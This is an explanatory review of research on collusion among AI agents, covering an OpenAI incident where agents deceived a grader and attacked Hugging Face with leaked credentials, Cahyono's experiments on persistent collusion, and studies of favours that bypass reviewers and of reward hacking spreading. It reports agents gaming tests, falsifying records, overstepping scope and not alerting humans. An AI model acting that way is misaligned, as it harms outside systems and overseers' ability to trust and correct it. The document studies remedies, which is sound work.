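At first, the agents mainly asked each other questions. The next morning, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent decided to delegate work instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent on the board while it was active. Some of the agents that received this work then delegated parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the second agent.

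The group developed rules as well as leaders. Agents named an "owner" for a shared resource and could post HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a plan. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It checked how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and acted only after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

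New practices spread by imitation, as the exploit did in the DeepMind experiment. One agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent appears to have come up with the same idea independently, and this time other agents adopted it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents had adopted signatures by 13 July, though one of them seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

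The agents were far from perfectly organised. One invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work.

A mistaken belief also spread through the board. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving their tasks. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would inspect their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Their days of joint work to deceive the grader gained them nothing. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it had submitted its answer and could not easily tell the others what had happened.

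This mistake led the agents to take an interest in Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records that would reveal how the grader worked. On 10 July, an agent found login details that people had accidentally exposed online, and it shared them on the board. Participation stayed at about 20% until the next morning, when an agent obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server and another confirmed that the method worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period then joined the attack. In both this case and the DeepMind experiment, the behaviour spread fastest once the agents had proof that it worked.

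### What the individual agents seem to have wanted

Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They had AI agents list the motives each one expressed, and most had several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
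| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

These motives suggest that the agents acted more because they had similar problems than because they were following orders. Nearly all wanted to pass their own test, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment. Many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

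Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks. Certain experiments could reveal something about the test but would probably ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents nearly out of budget. They also approached "poisoned" agents, which had already seen the answer and expected the grader to disqualify them. One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. It agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent tried to delay an experiment it had promised to run, until a peer told it that the result would "save hundreds".

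These sacrifices are evidence of more than self-interest, but they are often small, because an agent that expects to fail anyway loses almost nothing by helping others.

Many agents also knew that the attack was outside their task. The agent that gave "peers doing it" as its reason for carrying on had just noted that attacking outside systems exceeded the intended scope. Prover-mu also used the example of others as a justification, but its argument was about the risk of punishment.

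Agents also sometimes treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved the plan. The same deference could also hold agents back. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

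OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication started as a side effect of training in which agents learned to delegate work and cooperate. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, and they could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

Their findings about motives are also less certain than the table suggests. The transcripts were too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, to analyse them, and did not carefully check how it classified motives. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified some of the recorded commands or results. The known cases were small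 and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

### Why OpenAI's agents raised no alarm

Nearly a quarter of the DeepMind agents protested against the cheating. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which went on to do so.

OpenAI quotes some agents that saw what was happening on the board, called it unethical and declined to take part. A few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But most of those that objected just left or made small changes to their own plans, and agents that wanted guidance sometimes asked for it on the board.

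The difference may come partly from which agents were present. Every agent in the DeepMind experiment had access to the library, whether or not it was inclined to cheat. OpenAI's agents tended to find the board while already looking for a way around their task. Anderson points out that such agents may have been unusually receptive to bad examples, because the examples justified what they were already doing. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board were also a small fraction of the tens of thousands OpenAI had started.

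This selection makes it hard to measure how contagious the behaviour was. A high participation rate among agents on the board does not show that the board changed them. A fair test would take agents that were equally stuck, show the board to a random half and compare how many in each half went on to attack outside systems. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found the risk easy to reduce for now. Anderson suspects this may be partly because ideas that would really catch on are hard to simulate.

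The incentives also differed. Each fake proof in the DeepMind experiment took a problem away from everyone else, so honest agents had a reason to complain. OpenAI's agents were not competing for a limited supply of tasks, and the victims of their cheating were outside the group. If one agent found a way to deceive the grader, the others could use it too, and any agent that stopped the scheme would give up its own best chance of passing.

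Reporting was also easier for the DeepMind agents, which had a feedback channel, although nobody was reading it. OpenAI's agents had no obvious way to reach a human. One noticed a serious security breach but concluded that there was no user to tell. Others decided that reporting was not part of their task. The models themselves may also explain some of the difference, since OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards.

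These comparisons limit the argument for open channels. Every agent that found OpenAI's message board could read the others' plans, and anyone could read the German wiki, but neither led to anything like the protests in the DeepMind library. Visibility seems to help most when some observers have no stake in the cheating or are losing out because of it.

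## Why collusion persists once it has formed

OpenAI erased its agents' first message board in early July 2026, and within days the agents had built another. To end collusion for good, an operator needs to know what keeps it going, which may not be what started it. The operator could stop rewarding the collusion, replace some of the agents, wipe their memories or repair whatever caused it, but each measure works only if the collusion depends on what that measure changes.

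Cahyono tried all four on pairs of agents that were already colluding.

### Replaying the same pair many times

In Cahyono's game, the agents Alice and Bob earn points for correct verdicts on each other's work, under a rule that requires a complete log, which the channel cannot carry. After each episode, they learn whether they earned the points, and each writes a private reflection. Both keep a transcript of everything they have seen and written.

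Cahyono let each pair play for rewards until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. Two mutual acceptances suggest a pattern rather than a one-off judgement. Cahyono then repeatedly resumed play from the same saved history, changing one thing each time.

Every condition begins with the same pair, the same past and the same upcoming tasks, so any difference between conditions must come from the change being tested or from randomness in the models' answers, which averages out over many histories. If one group of pairs lost its reward and a different group kept it, the results might differ because one group was more inclined to collude from the start. Cahyono used 45 histories, 15 each from GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, along with some control pairs, for 1,325 runs, most about five episodes long.

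The design also works only if the agents do not collude by default. Cahyono had 15 pairs of each model play ten episodes without any reward, and there was no episode in which both agents accepted. The reward therefore starts the collusion, and if a pair keeps colluding after the reward is removed, the cause must be the pair's history.

### When the reward stops

The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after each change.

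| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward without notice had little or no effect. The agents still had instructions to maximise their reward, so they may have assumed that someone was still counting points. Cahyono therefore repeated the test with a notice at the start of each episode that rewards had ended and the verification rule had not changed. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. GPT-6-Luna colluded less after the notice, but only in eight of its 15 histories. Deleting the instruction to maximise reward as well made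 no further difference, leaving the rate at 59%.

After the notice, the nine pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement colluded in all 43 of their episodes, even though the agreement no longer benefited them.

When Cahyono deducted ten points for each acceptance without the complete log, without explaining why, collusion did not fall significantly in any model. The penalty was mild, however, because an agent that accepted good work without the log earned ten points and lost ten, which left it no worse off than if it had wrongly rejected the work. A larger penalty might have had more effect.

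With the audit message, the agents lost the same number of points but also learned that they had broken the rule. GPT-6-Luna's collusion fell in all 15 histories. DeepSeek's fell slightly, and Gemini's fell too little to rule out chance. GPT-6-Luna evidently responded much more to the explanation than to the loss of points.

The milder changes may have had an effect even though the results were not statistically significant. The test counts only whether collusion rose or fell in each of 15 histories, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. GPT-6-Luna's drop from 83% to 66% under the unexplained penalty may be real. DeepSeek and Gemini colluded almost all the time, which could hide a weakening that had not yet changed their verdicts. All the histories come from pairs that began to collude within ten rewarded episodes, and Cahyono acknowledges that slower pairs might give up colluding more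 easily.

Whether collusion survives an announcement that the reward has stopped may also depend on the task, even with the same model. In a small pilot, Cahyono had GPT-6-Luna agents answer questions by searching a database instead of checking code. When the reward stopped without notice, the five pairs that had begun to collude continued in 12 of 25 episodes, about the same rate as with the reward. They colluded in one of 25 episodes when told the reward had stopped, and in one of 20 after the audit message.

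### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. For example, an iron bar placed in a strong magnetic field stays magnetized after the field is removed. Similarly, two pairs of agents can face the same task, with no reward for either, and behave in opposite ways because one pair once earned rewards and the other never did.

Larger groups can show hysteresis, meaning that a behavior needs less support to persist than to start, because members reinforce one another. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) asked agents running on two small language models whether they would adopt a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston if a given number of their peers believed it. They also asked agents that already believed the claim whether they would keep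 it. Agents needed more peer support to adopt an implausible claim than to keep it.

This difference is enough to produce hysteresis. Suppose agents adopt a claim when six of their ten neighbours believe it, and drop it only when fewer than two do. If four neighbours believe it, neither believers nor doubters change their minds. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added permanent believers to a group of 30 agents until everyone believed the claim, then gradually removed them. The group still believed the claim after the last permanent believer was removed. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and that needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims.

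Not every opinion persists like this. De Marzo and colleagues added 225 stubborn supporters of non-renewable energy to a group of 50 agents, and the group returned to favoring renewable energy after those supporters left.

The agents in De Marzo and colleagues' groups remember nothing between answers, so each answer effectively comes from a newcomer. Replacing the agents one at a time should therefore not free a stuck group. Cahyono's agents, by contrast, each have a record of their past actions, and the collusion seems to depend on that record.

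Cahyono tested this by limiting how far back five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember after the reward stopped. With their full history, the pairs colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. When they could remember only the last five episodes, they colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the second five. When they could remember only the last two, they stopped colluding at once.

The GPT-6-Luna pairs with a five-episode memory stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though they could still see themselves accepting each other's work without a reward. Colluding was therefore not enough by itself to keep them colluding. The comparison with a magnet is imperfect for this model, because its collusion lasts only while the agents can still see enough evidence that it used to be rewarded. The result comes from only five pairs, and from the model that was least inclined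 to collude after the notice.

### Habit or precedent

Language models often continue patterns they find in their context, so colluding agents might just be repeating themselves. Cahyono's control experiment, which allowed pairs to accept summaries before they had begun to collude, helps to test this. Those pairs had mostly rejected each other's work until then, so they would have kept rejecting it if they were only repeating themselves. Instead, the pairs accepted in 268 of 270 verdicts over three episodes, compared with 263 of 270 for agents with no history.

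The control is weakest for DeepSeek, whose agents had rejected only about twice on average and so had little to repeat. Another important limitation is that the control agents received a clear instruction that changed what they were allowed to do, whereas the colluders in the main experiment learned only that the rule they had been ignoring was still in force. The control shows that the agents do not repeat themselves blindly, but they may still follow precedent when nothing new contradicts it.

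A closer test would start with pairs that had properly accepted summaries under the lenient rule, then introduce the strict rule. If the pairs kept accepting, a record of past acceptances would be enough to explain the behaviour, without any history of rule-breaking.

### Which memories sustain it

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every history. Cahyono also stopped the reward without notice and deleted only one part of both agents' memories, with these results:

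| Deleted from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Chat | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended heavily on the chat, but the chat alone was not enough to sustain it. When Cahyono deleted both the reflections and the reasons for verdicts but left the chat, collusion fell to 3%. DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was missing.

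Without the chat, Gemini pairs that had drifted into accepting colluded in 22% of episodes, but pairs that had explicitly agreed to accept colluded in 96%. The higher rate is surprising because those pairs had made their agreement in the chat. Cahyono suggests that the agents had also restated it elsewhere, perhaps in their reasons for verdicts. Only five Gemini pairs had made such an agreement, so the difference may partly reflect those particular pairs.

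An operator who clears the chat but not the agents' notes may therefore leave the collusion in place. These agents kept complete transcripts, so the result could differ for agents that store summaries or look up only a few past events at a time.

Agents can also recover old behaviour from records outside their memories. In one of Cahyono's pilot markets, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of trades and charged the same price as before. That price was clearly above the competitive level in only one of five sessions, so the result is better evidence of how a price can persist than of how collusion can.

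### Replacing one of the agents

Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the replacement never accepted work that lacked the required evidence, so no pair colluded. But its partner still accepted such work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

The newcomer's refusals had some influence, since GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents had accepted more often with their old partners, in 88% and 100% of verdicts. When Cahyono told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent that its partner was new, it accepted 73% of the time, the same rate as when it had not been told, and none of its 146 explanations mentioned the change.

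If the reward continued, collusion usually came back. Cahyono counted it as re-formed when both agents had accepted in two episodes within five episodes of the replacement:

| Model | One colluder kept | Both agents new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 runs | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The newcomers always began by rejecting and learned from the reward to accept. With GPT-6-Luna, the remaining colluder may have done little to persuade them. It accepted in 75% of its verdicts and its new partner in 40%, so both would have accepted in 30% of episodes if they had decided independently, and they actually did so in 33%. In pairs of new agents, each agent accepted in 31% of verdicts, so both would have accepted in about 10% of episodes, and they actually did so in 12%. Collusion returned faster mainly because one agent was already willing.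 With Gemini, the colluder also seems to have influenced the newcomer, because newcomers accepted in 49% of their verdicts when paired with a colluder, compared with 22% in pairs of new agents.

Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model from the remaining colluder, although Keppo and colleagues found that mixing types of agent can weaken collusion in markets. When both agents were new, the same combinations of models began to collude in only 38 of 90 runs. In all six combinations, collusion was more common with a colluder present, but it formed clearly sooner in only two.

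How quickly collusion returned depended largely on the newcomer's model. DeepSeek accepts collusion readily, and collusion re-formed in 27 of the 30 runs in which a DeepSeek agent joined a colluder of another model. It re-formed in 13 of the 30 runs that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini. Cahyono tested these mixed pairs only with the reward in place, so the results do not show whether a colluder could draw in another model without the reward.

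### Why Q-learning agents need their old partners

Pricing agents that learn to collude through Q-learning can stop colluding when they are given a new partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of these agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used, then matched agents from separate training runs and switched off further learning. Collusion disappeared, and profits fell to about the competitive level on average. When the agents could keep learning, much of the collusion returned, but too slowly to be practical in a real market. Their original training had taken over two million rounds on average.

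The agents had adapted too closely to the partners they trained with. Two pairs can settle on the same high price and still respond very differently to other combinations of prices, which they rarely visit, so agents from different pairs may never reach the high price together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that agents from pairs that had settled on the same price lost about as much collusion with new partners as other agents did.

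Q-learning agents can also collude without this dependence on a partner. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price, the agents learned to charge high prices in some versions of the market and kept doing so with new partners. They could no longer adapt to a particular rival's reactions. Cahyono's colluders may be similar, since they seem to have learned that a summary is enough evidence, a belief that applies to any partner.

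The comparison has a serious weakness, because the games differ as well as the agents. Accepting good work earns points whatever the partner does, but a high price is profitable only if the rival keeps its price high too. A language model that sets prices might therefore stop colluding when its rival changes.

Cahyono tried to test this with GPT-6-Luna in the same kind of market. Collusion formed in three of five pilot runs. Over the next ten rounds of each of those runs, prices were within the range that counted as collusive in all 30 rounds if both sellers remained, but in only nine of 30 if Cahyono replaced one. Prices left that range because new sellers started above even the monopoly level, not because competition returned. Because the agents did not compete by default, the pilot could not show whether collusion had persisted.

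Experiments with people also suggest that collusion in markets depends on who the partners are. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, let students discuss prices by chat, and the students kept colluding successfully after the chat was switched off. Chowdhury and Crede (2020), in *Post-Cartel Tacit Collusion*, found the same in groups of three, with or without fines. They attribute this partly to prices staying where they were and partly to what cartel members had learned about each other. When they regrouped participants with strangers, the collusion did not continue, even though the strangers had also had a chance to form cartels.

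Keeping the same partner also helps agents reach high prices in the first place. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) randomly assigned Q-learning pricing agents either to keep one partner or to change partners regularly. During training, agents with a fixed partner earned more than the others by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The agents also did worse with an unfamiliar partner after training, but Arslan and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the agents had adapted to their old partner or because meeting any new partner makes agents do worse.

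Cahyono's study did not pair two colluders that had never met. Doing so would help settle how far language models depend on their partners. If each had learned only that summaries are acceptable, they should accept each other's work from the first episode. If they hesitated, something specific to the original pair must have helped sustain the collusion.

### Repairing the cause

Cahyono's most reliable remedy, apart from wiping both agents' memories, was to make the rule possible to follow. Colluding agents read a notice that the channel could now carry complete logs, and Cahyono planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. The colluders changed their behaviour immediately, without having to be caught first. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and two of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

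The test does not show how much faulty work the repair kept out, because Cahyono did not plant the same faults while the channel was still too narrow. The cause was also unusually easy to find because it was built into the game. In a market, where the cause may be the profit from high prices, there may be no equivalent repair.

The quick recovery suggests that the agents had learned something quite narrow, and smaller tests on ten GPT-6-Luna histories support this. In one, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner's complete log had arrived, and the partner lost ten points if the agent honestly answered "no". The colluders had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but none lied to protect a partner. In another test, Bob told Alice that his answer might be wrong and asked her to accept it anyway. Colluding agents accepted the wrong work in only two of 27 cases. When no messages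 could get through, they accepted work in four of 60 cases.

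## Emergent behaviour, design fault or misaligned model

When Cahyono widened the channel so that complete logs could pass, the colluding pairs immediately went back to proper checking. This suggests that the impossible rule caused the collusion. But the same pairs had kept colluding after their reward stopped, and one model gave up more readily than the others, so the rule may not be the whole explanation.

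Researchers explain collusion among AI agents in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. Some think it emerges from interaction, when agents that behave well alone develop a harmful pattern together. If so, the operator should change the institutions around the agents, for example by adding an arbitrator, audits or penalties. Others see a design fault, such as a bad rule, reward or grader, and would fix it. Still others think the models are already disposed to collude and the group only exposes this. In that case, developers need to change how they train the models.

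### Groups that go wrong in fifteen settings

The interaction reading is based on the idea that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 simulated settings for such effects. The table shows eight of these settings.

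| Setting | What the agents did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers that can message each other | Raised prices or kept them high | 4 of 15 runs |
| Three agents queueing for one computer | The first moved the third ahead of the second | 4 of 6 runs |
| A drone with a map guiding one without | Gave false information | 72 of 128 reports |
| Ten agents and a summariser judging a false news story | Finally judged it true | 6 of 10 runs |
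| A medical team with one biased doctor | Adopted the doctor's wrong plan | 0 of 10 runs, or 10 of 10 if told the doctor was highly experienced |
| Travel and trading teams with ambiguous requests | Went ahead without asking | Every run |
| A warehouse packer that loses points while idle | Did the picker's job | 9 of 10 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0 of 10 with GPT-4o-mini |
| Two agents passing a secret number past a censor | Succeeded | 0 of 10 runs |

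The ambiguous requests are the best evidence for emergence, because Huang and colleagues also tested the model alone. GPT-4o always asked what the user meant when it received the request directly, but never when it worked in a team. However, each team member also had instructions for a narrow role, and a lone agent with the same instructions might not have asked either.

In the queue, the agents formed something close to a coalition. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, and computer time was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that had finished a stage could move another to the front. The first agent often chose the third, in several runs giving "Creating an ally" as its reason, and the third often did the same for the first. When moving another agent was free, the two tended to use up all the cheap hours, and the second agent never finished its job.

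Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, but the alliance completed two jobs while shutting out one agent, and the ordinary queue would have completed none. In that queue, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little time at the cheap rate for any second stage, and no agent could afford the later price. A single rule change, charging $80 for moving another agent, made the alliance shorter.

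Huang and colleagues conclude that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks by themselves. The conference version, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, calls for "mechanism-level rather than agent-level safety design". Their evidence comes mainly from changing the agents' prompts. In one setting, five agents shared a server that slowed down for everyone if they asked for too much. Telling them to put the server's limit before their own results reduced the overload but did not end it. This shows that such instructions can be too weak, but not whether different training or a monitor on each agent would work.

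The warehouse result is also hard to explain by interaction alone. Under identical rules, one model nearly always abandoned its role, while the other never did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the more capable model was better at pursuing its reward. They also suspect that the penalty for idling caused the switch, though they did not test the warehouse without that penalty.

### Favours that bypass a reviewer

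Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied what agents do when an official procedure stops working. Two agents have separate tasks in one code base, and each can edit only the files it owns. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that belongs to the other, the owner. Their instructions require such changes to go through a reviewer. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer is unavailable for the remaining ten.

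The owner can still edit its own file, so it can do the requester a favour that nobody has reviewed. It gains nothing from this, because the agents have separate rewards and the owner never needs help in return. Across four models, owners nevertheless did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs. In a second test, built from real open-source projects, they did so in 95% of runs.

Some tasks were set up so that the obvious change would break an absent team's software. On these tasks, 43.7% of the favours did break it, although a safe alternative always existed. The agents may only have been trying to help, but the result still fits the definition of collusion, because their coordination raised the requester's score while breaking the rules and sometimes harming outsiders.

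Choudhury and colleagues then changed the conditions for GPT-6-Luna:

| Change | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| Agents told to edit only what their own task needs | 0% |
| No shared channel | 20% |
| Owner limited to 4 turns instead of 15 | 0% |
| Owner limited to 4 turns but told to help | 87% |

The rule about requests failed because it restricted requesters rather than owners. Requesters obeyed it, but owners saw the requests to the reviewer in the shared channel and acted on them unasked. Restricting owners to their own tasks ended the favours, but requesters then could not finish their work. The underlying fault remained, because the required reviewer was still absent. A test equivalent to Cahyono's wider channel would be to bring the reviewer back partway through and see whether the favours stopped.

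Telling agents about the damage did not stop them from bypassing the reviewer, but they more often chose a safe way to do it. In a test made up entirely of traps, an automatic check showed the agents which earlier edits had broken the absent team's software. The share of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 20.7%, while favours became slightly more common.

A faulty procedure explains how the owner was able to do favours, but not why it did them. No reward encouraged it to help, and when turns were scarce it stopped helping and still finished its own work. The model seems to help when it has turns to spare, which sounds more like a disposition than a fault in the procedure.

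### Why classifying failures does not settle the cause

Those who blame design faults often cite classifications of failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven popular systems for running agents together and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a breakdown that attributes about 42% of failures to specification and design and 37% to misalignment between agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient" to fix the full range of failures, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly structured organisation.

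This classification mostly concerns agents that fail to complete a task together, whereas colluding agents cooperate too well. It uses "misalignment between agents" to mean lost information and conflicting assumptions, not harmful goals. It counts unclear roles and missing stopping rules as design failures, so a reviewing rule that is impossible to follow would also count as one. But that label would not show whether a better rule would end the behaviour.

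*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns against treating such labels as definitive explanations, because several causes can interact in one failure. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) argues that lists of group risks can establish that collusion occurs, but that it takes an experiment to show which rules or combinations of agents are enough to produce it.

### A disposition that every copy shares

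Anderson's argument for the disposition reading does not require agents to have a lasting secret goal. An agent may behave well in most situations but break the rules in a particular one because it pursues its score so strongly there. Copies of a model share this weakness, so when one copy breaks the rules, others in the same situation are likely to do the same.

An agent may change its peers' behaviour by passing them an idea, as on OpenAI's message board. Many agents may also change their behaviour without any contact, because they come across the same thing in a shared environment such as a company's code base. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family. These failures do not depend on consistent long-term goals, so evidence that agents lack such goals would be little reassurance.

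Anderson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, cannot show how much the models' dispositions contributed, because OpenAI had switched off monitoring and was using models with reduced safeguards. Anderson calls the conclusions somewhat speculative.

Comparisons between models provide some evidence that their dispositions differ, but not that those dispositions are fixed. In Choudhury and colleagues' main test, GPT-6-Luna did favours on about 70% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on about 29%. On the tasks from real projects, the order reversed, with 56% for GPT-6-Luna and 89% for Claude. However, at most 1.4% of Claude's favours on trap tasks did damage, compared with 25% to 75% for the other three models, so a model can be very willing to bypass a procedure and still be careful not to cause harm.

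### The same model alone and in a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) came closest to separating the three explanations. Agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test.

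GPT-5.6-Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions rather than to belonging to a group. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with four of 68 for agents in teams without it.

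Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But most of this effect may come from seeing an example that works, whoever wrote it. When Vaid presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is strong evidence that the models differ in disposition, since the faulty test and the record were still there. It does not show which part of training was responsible, because models from different companies differ in many ways. It also does not show that Claude models in general resist bad examples. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Claude Opus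 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Two cases, three readings

The DeepMind swarm had an obvious design fault in its grader, since a sound one would have stopped every fake in that run. But Paglieri and colleagues blame the institutions, which gave the whistleblowers no power to act. If they are right, patching the grader is not enough, because an operator can patch only the flaws it knows about. The next exploit could spread through the same library, and the whistleblowers would again be unable to stop it. Rerunning the swarm with a working complaints channel would test this.

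The role of the model's disposition is harder to judge because all 100 agents ran the same model. Some cheated and others blew the whistle, so the model alone can't explain what each agent did. Still, if the agents had run a model that reliably reported flaws, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, there might have been no cheating for others to copy.

The quick recovery after the repair in Cahyono's game supports the design-fault explanation. Interaction between the partners seems to have mattered less, since colluders often kept accepting summaries after losing their partner.

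Cahyono excuses the start of the collusion as an adaptation to an impossible rule, but finds it "harder to justify" that the agents kept colluding after the reward had stopped and with a new partner.

The case against the agents is weaker than this suggests, because stopping the reward removed only one of the two faults. The channel was still too narrow, so an agent that obeyed the rule would have had to reject all work, including good work. Agents that had never earned a reward did so, which shows that the colluders' history also mattered. But it is hard to call the colluders misaligned for continuing to work around an obstacle that was still there.

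### An experiment that would separate the readings

A decisive experiment would start from many runs saved just before an agent decides whether to break a rule. Researchers would resume each run several times and vary three factors, separately and together: whether the agent has live partners or a recording of the same partners' messages, whether the design fault is present or repaired, and which of two versions of a model the agent runs on. The two versions would differ only in one part of their alignment training.

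If live interaction is the cause, agents should break the rule more often with partners that can react than with a recording. If the fault is the cause, repairing it should end the behaviour in both versions of the model. If disposition is the cause, the two versions should differ when everything else is the same. The researchers should also introduce a different fault afterwards, because a repair can remove the opportunity to misbehave without changing the model's willingness. Vaid and Cahyono each carried out parts of this design, but neither compared versions of a model that differed only in training.

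Several causes may well be necessary at once. In one of Vaid's experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna cheated 96% of the time when the record contained one accepted cheat and 44% of the time when it contained none. Removing the example therefore prevented about half of the cheating, while using Claude Opus 5.5 in a similar test prevented all of it. These effects add up to more than 100%, so we can't assign each cause a separate share of the cheating.

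The three explanations are compatible, and the choice between them matters mainly for deciding where to spend effort. Repairing a fault can work immediately, but only if somebody has found it. Better institutions can limit the damage from unknown faults, provided that someone controls the whole system. Training is the only remedy that stays with a model when other people build it into their own systems.

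### Judging conduct without judging motives

An operator could also ignore the cause and look only at what the agents do. Competition policy takes roughly this approach. An authority does not need to know what sellers wanted if it can show that they agreed on prices. High prices alone are usually lawful, so the authority still has to find conduct behind them, such as an agreement or an exchange of plans.

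Huang and colleagues go further and judge collusion by prices alone. Their formal definition requires that sellers avoid undercutting because of how the others would respond, but in the experiment they counted a run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more for a product that cost 10. This test is enough to show that customers may need protection, and it avoids the question of whether a language model can intend anything.

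The drawback is that the right remedy depends on the cause. Sellers may keep prices high to avoid retaliation or because they never properly tried lower ones. Hiding rivals' prices might help in the first case, but the second calls for better exploration. *Flag Game* (2026) makes a similar point about swarms that reach a false conclusion. It may be that no agent had good evidence, that some had it but didn't share it, or that they shared it and the others overruled them. Supplying more evidence is the obvious remedy only in the first of these cases.

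The right fix for Vaid's agents depends on why they copied an accepted cheat. They may have taken its acceptance as permission, in which case the operator should correct the labels in the record. If they copied it because it showed them a method that worked, the operator should remove the code instead.

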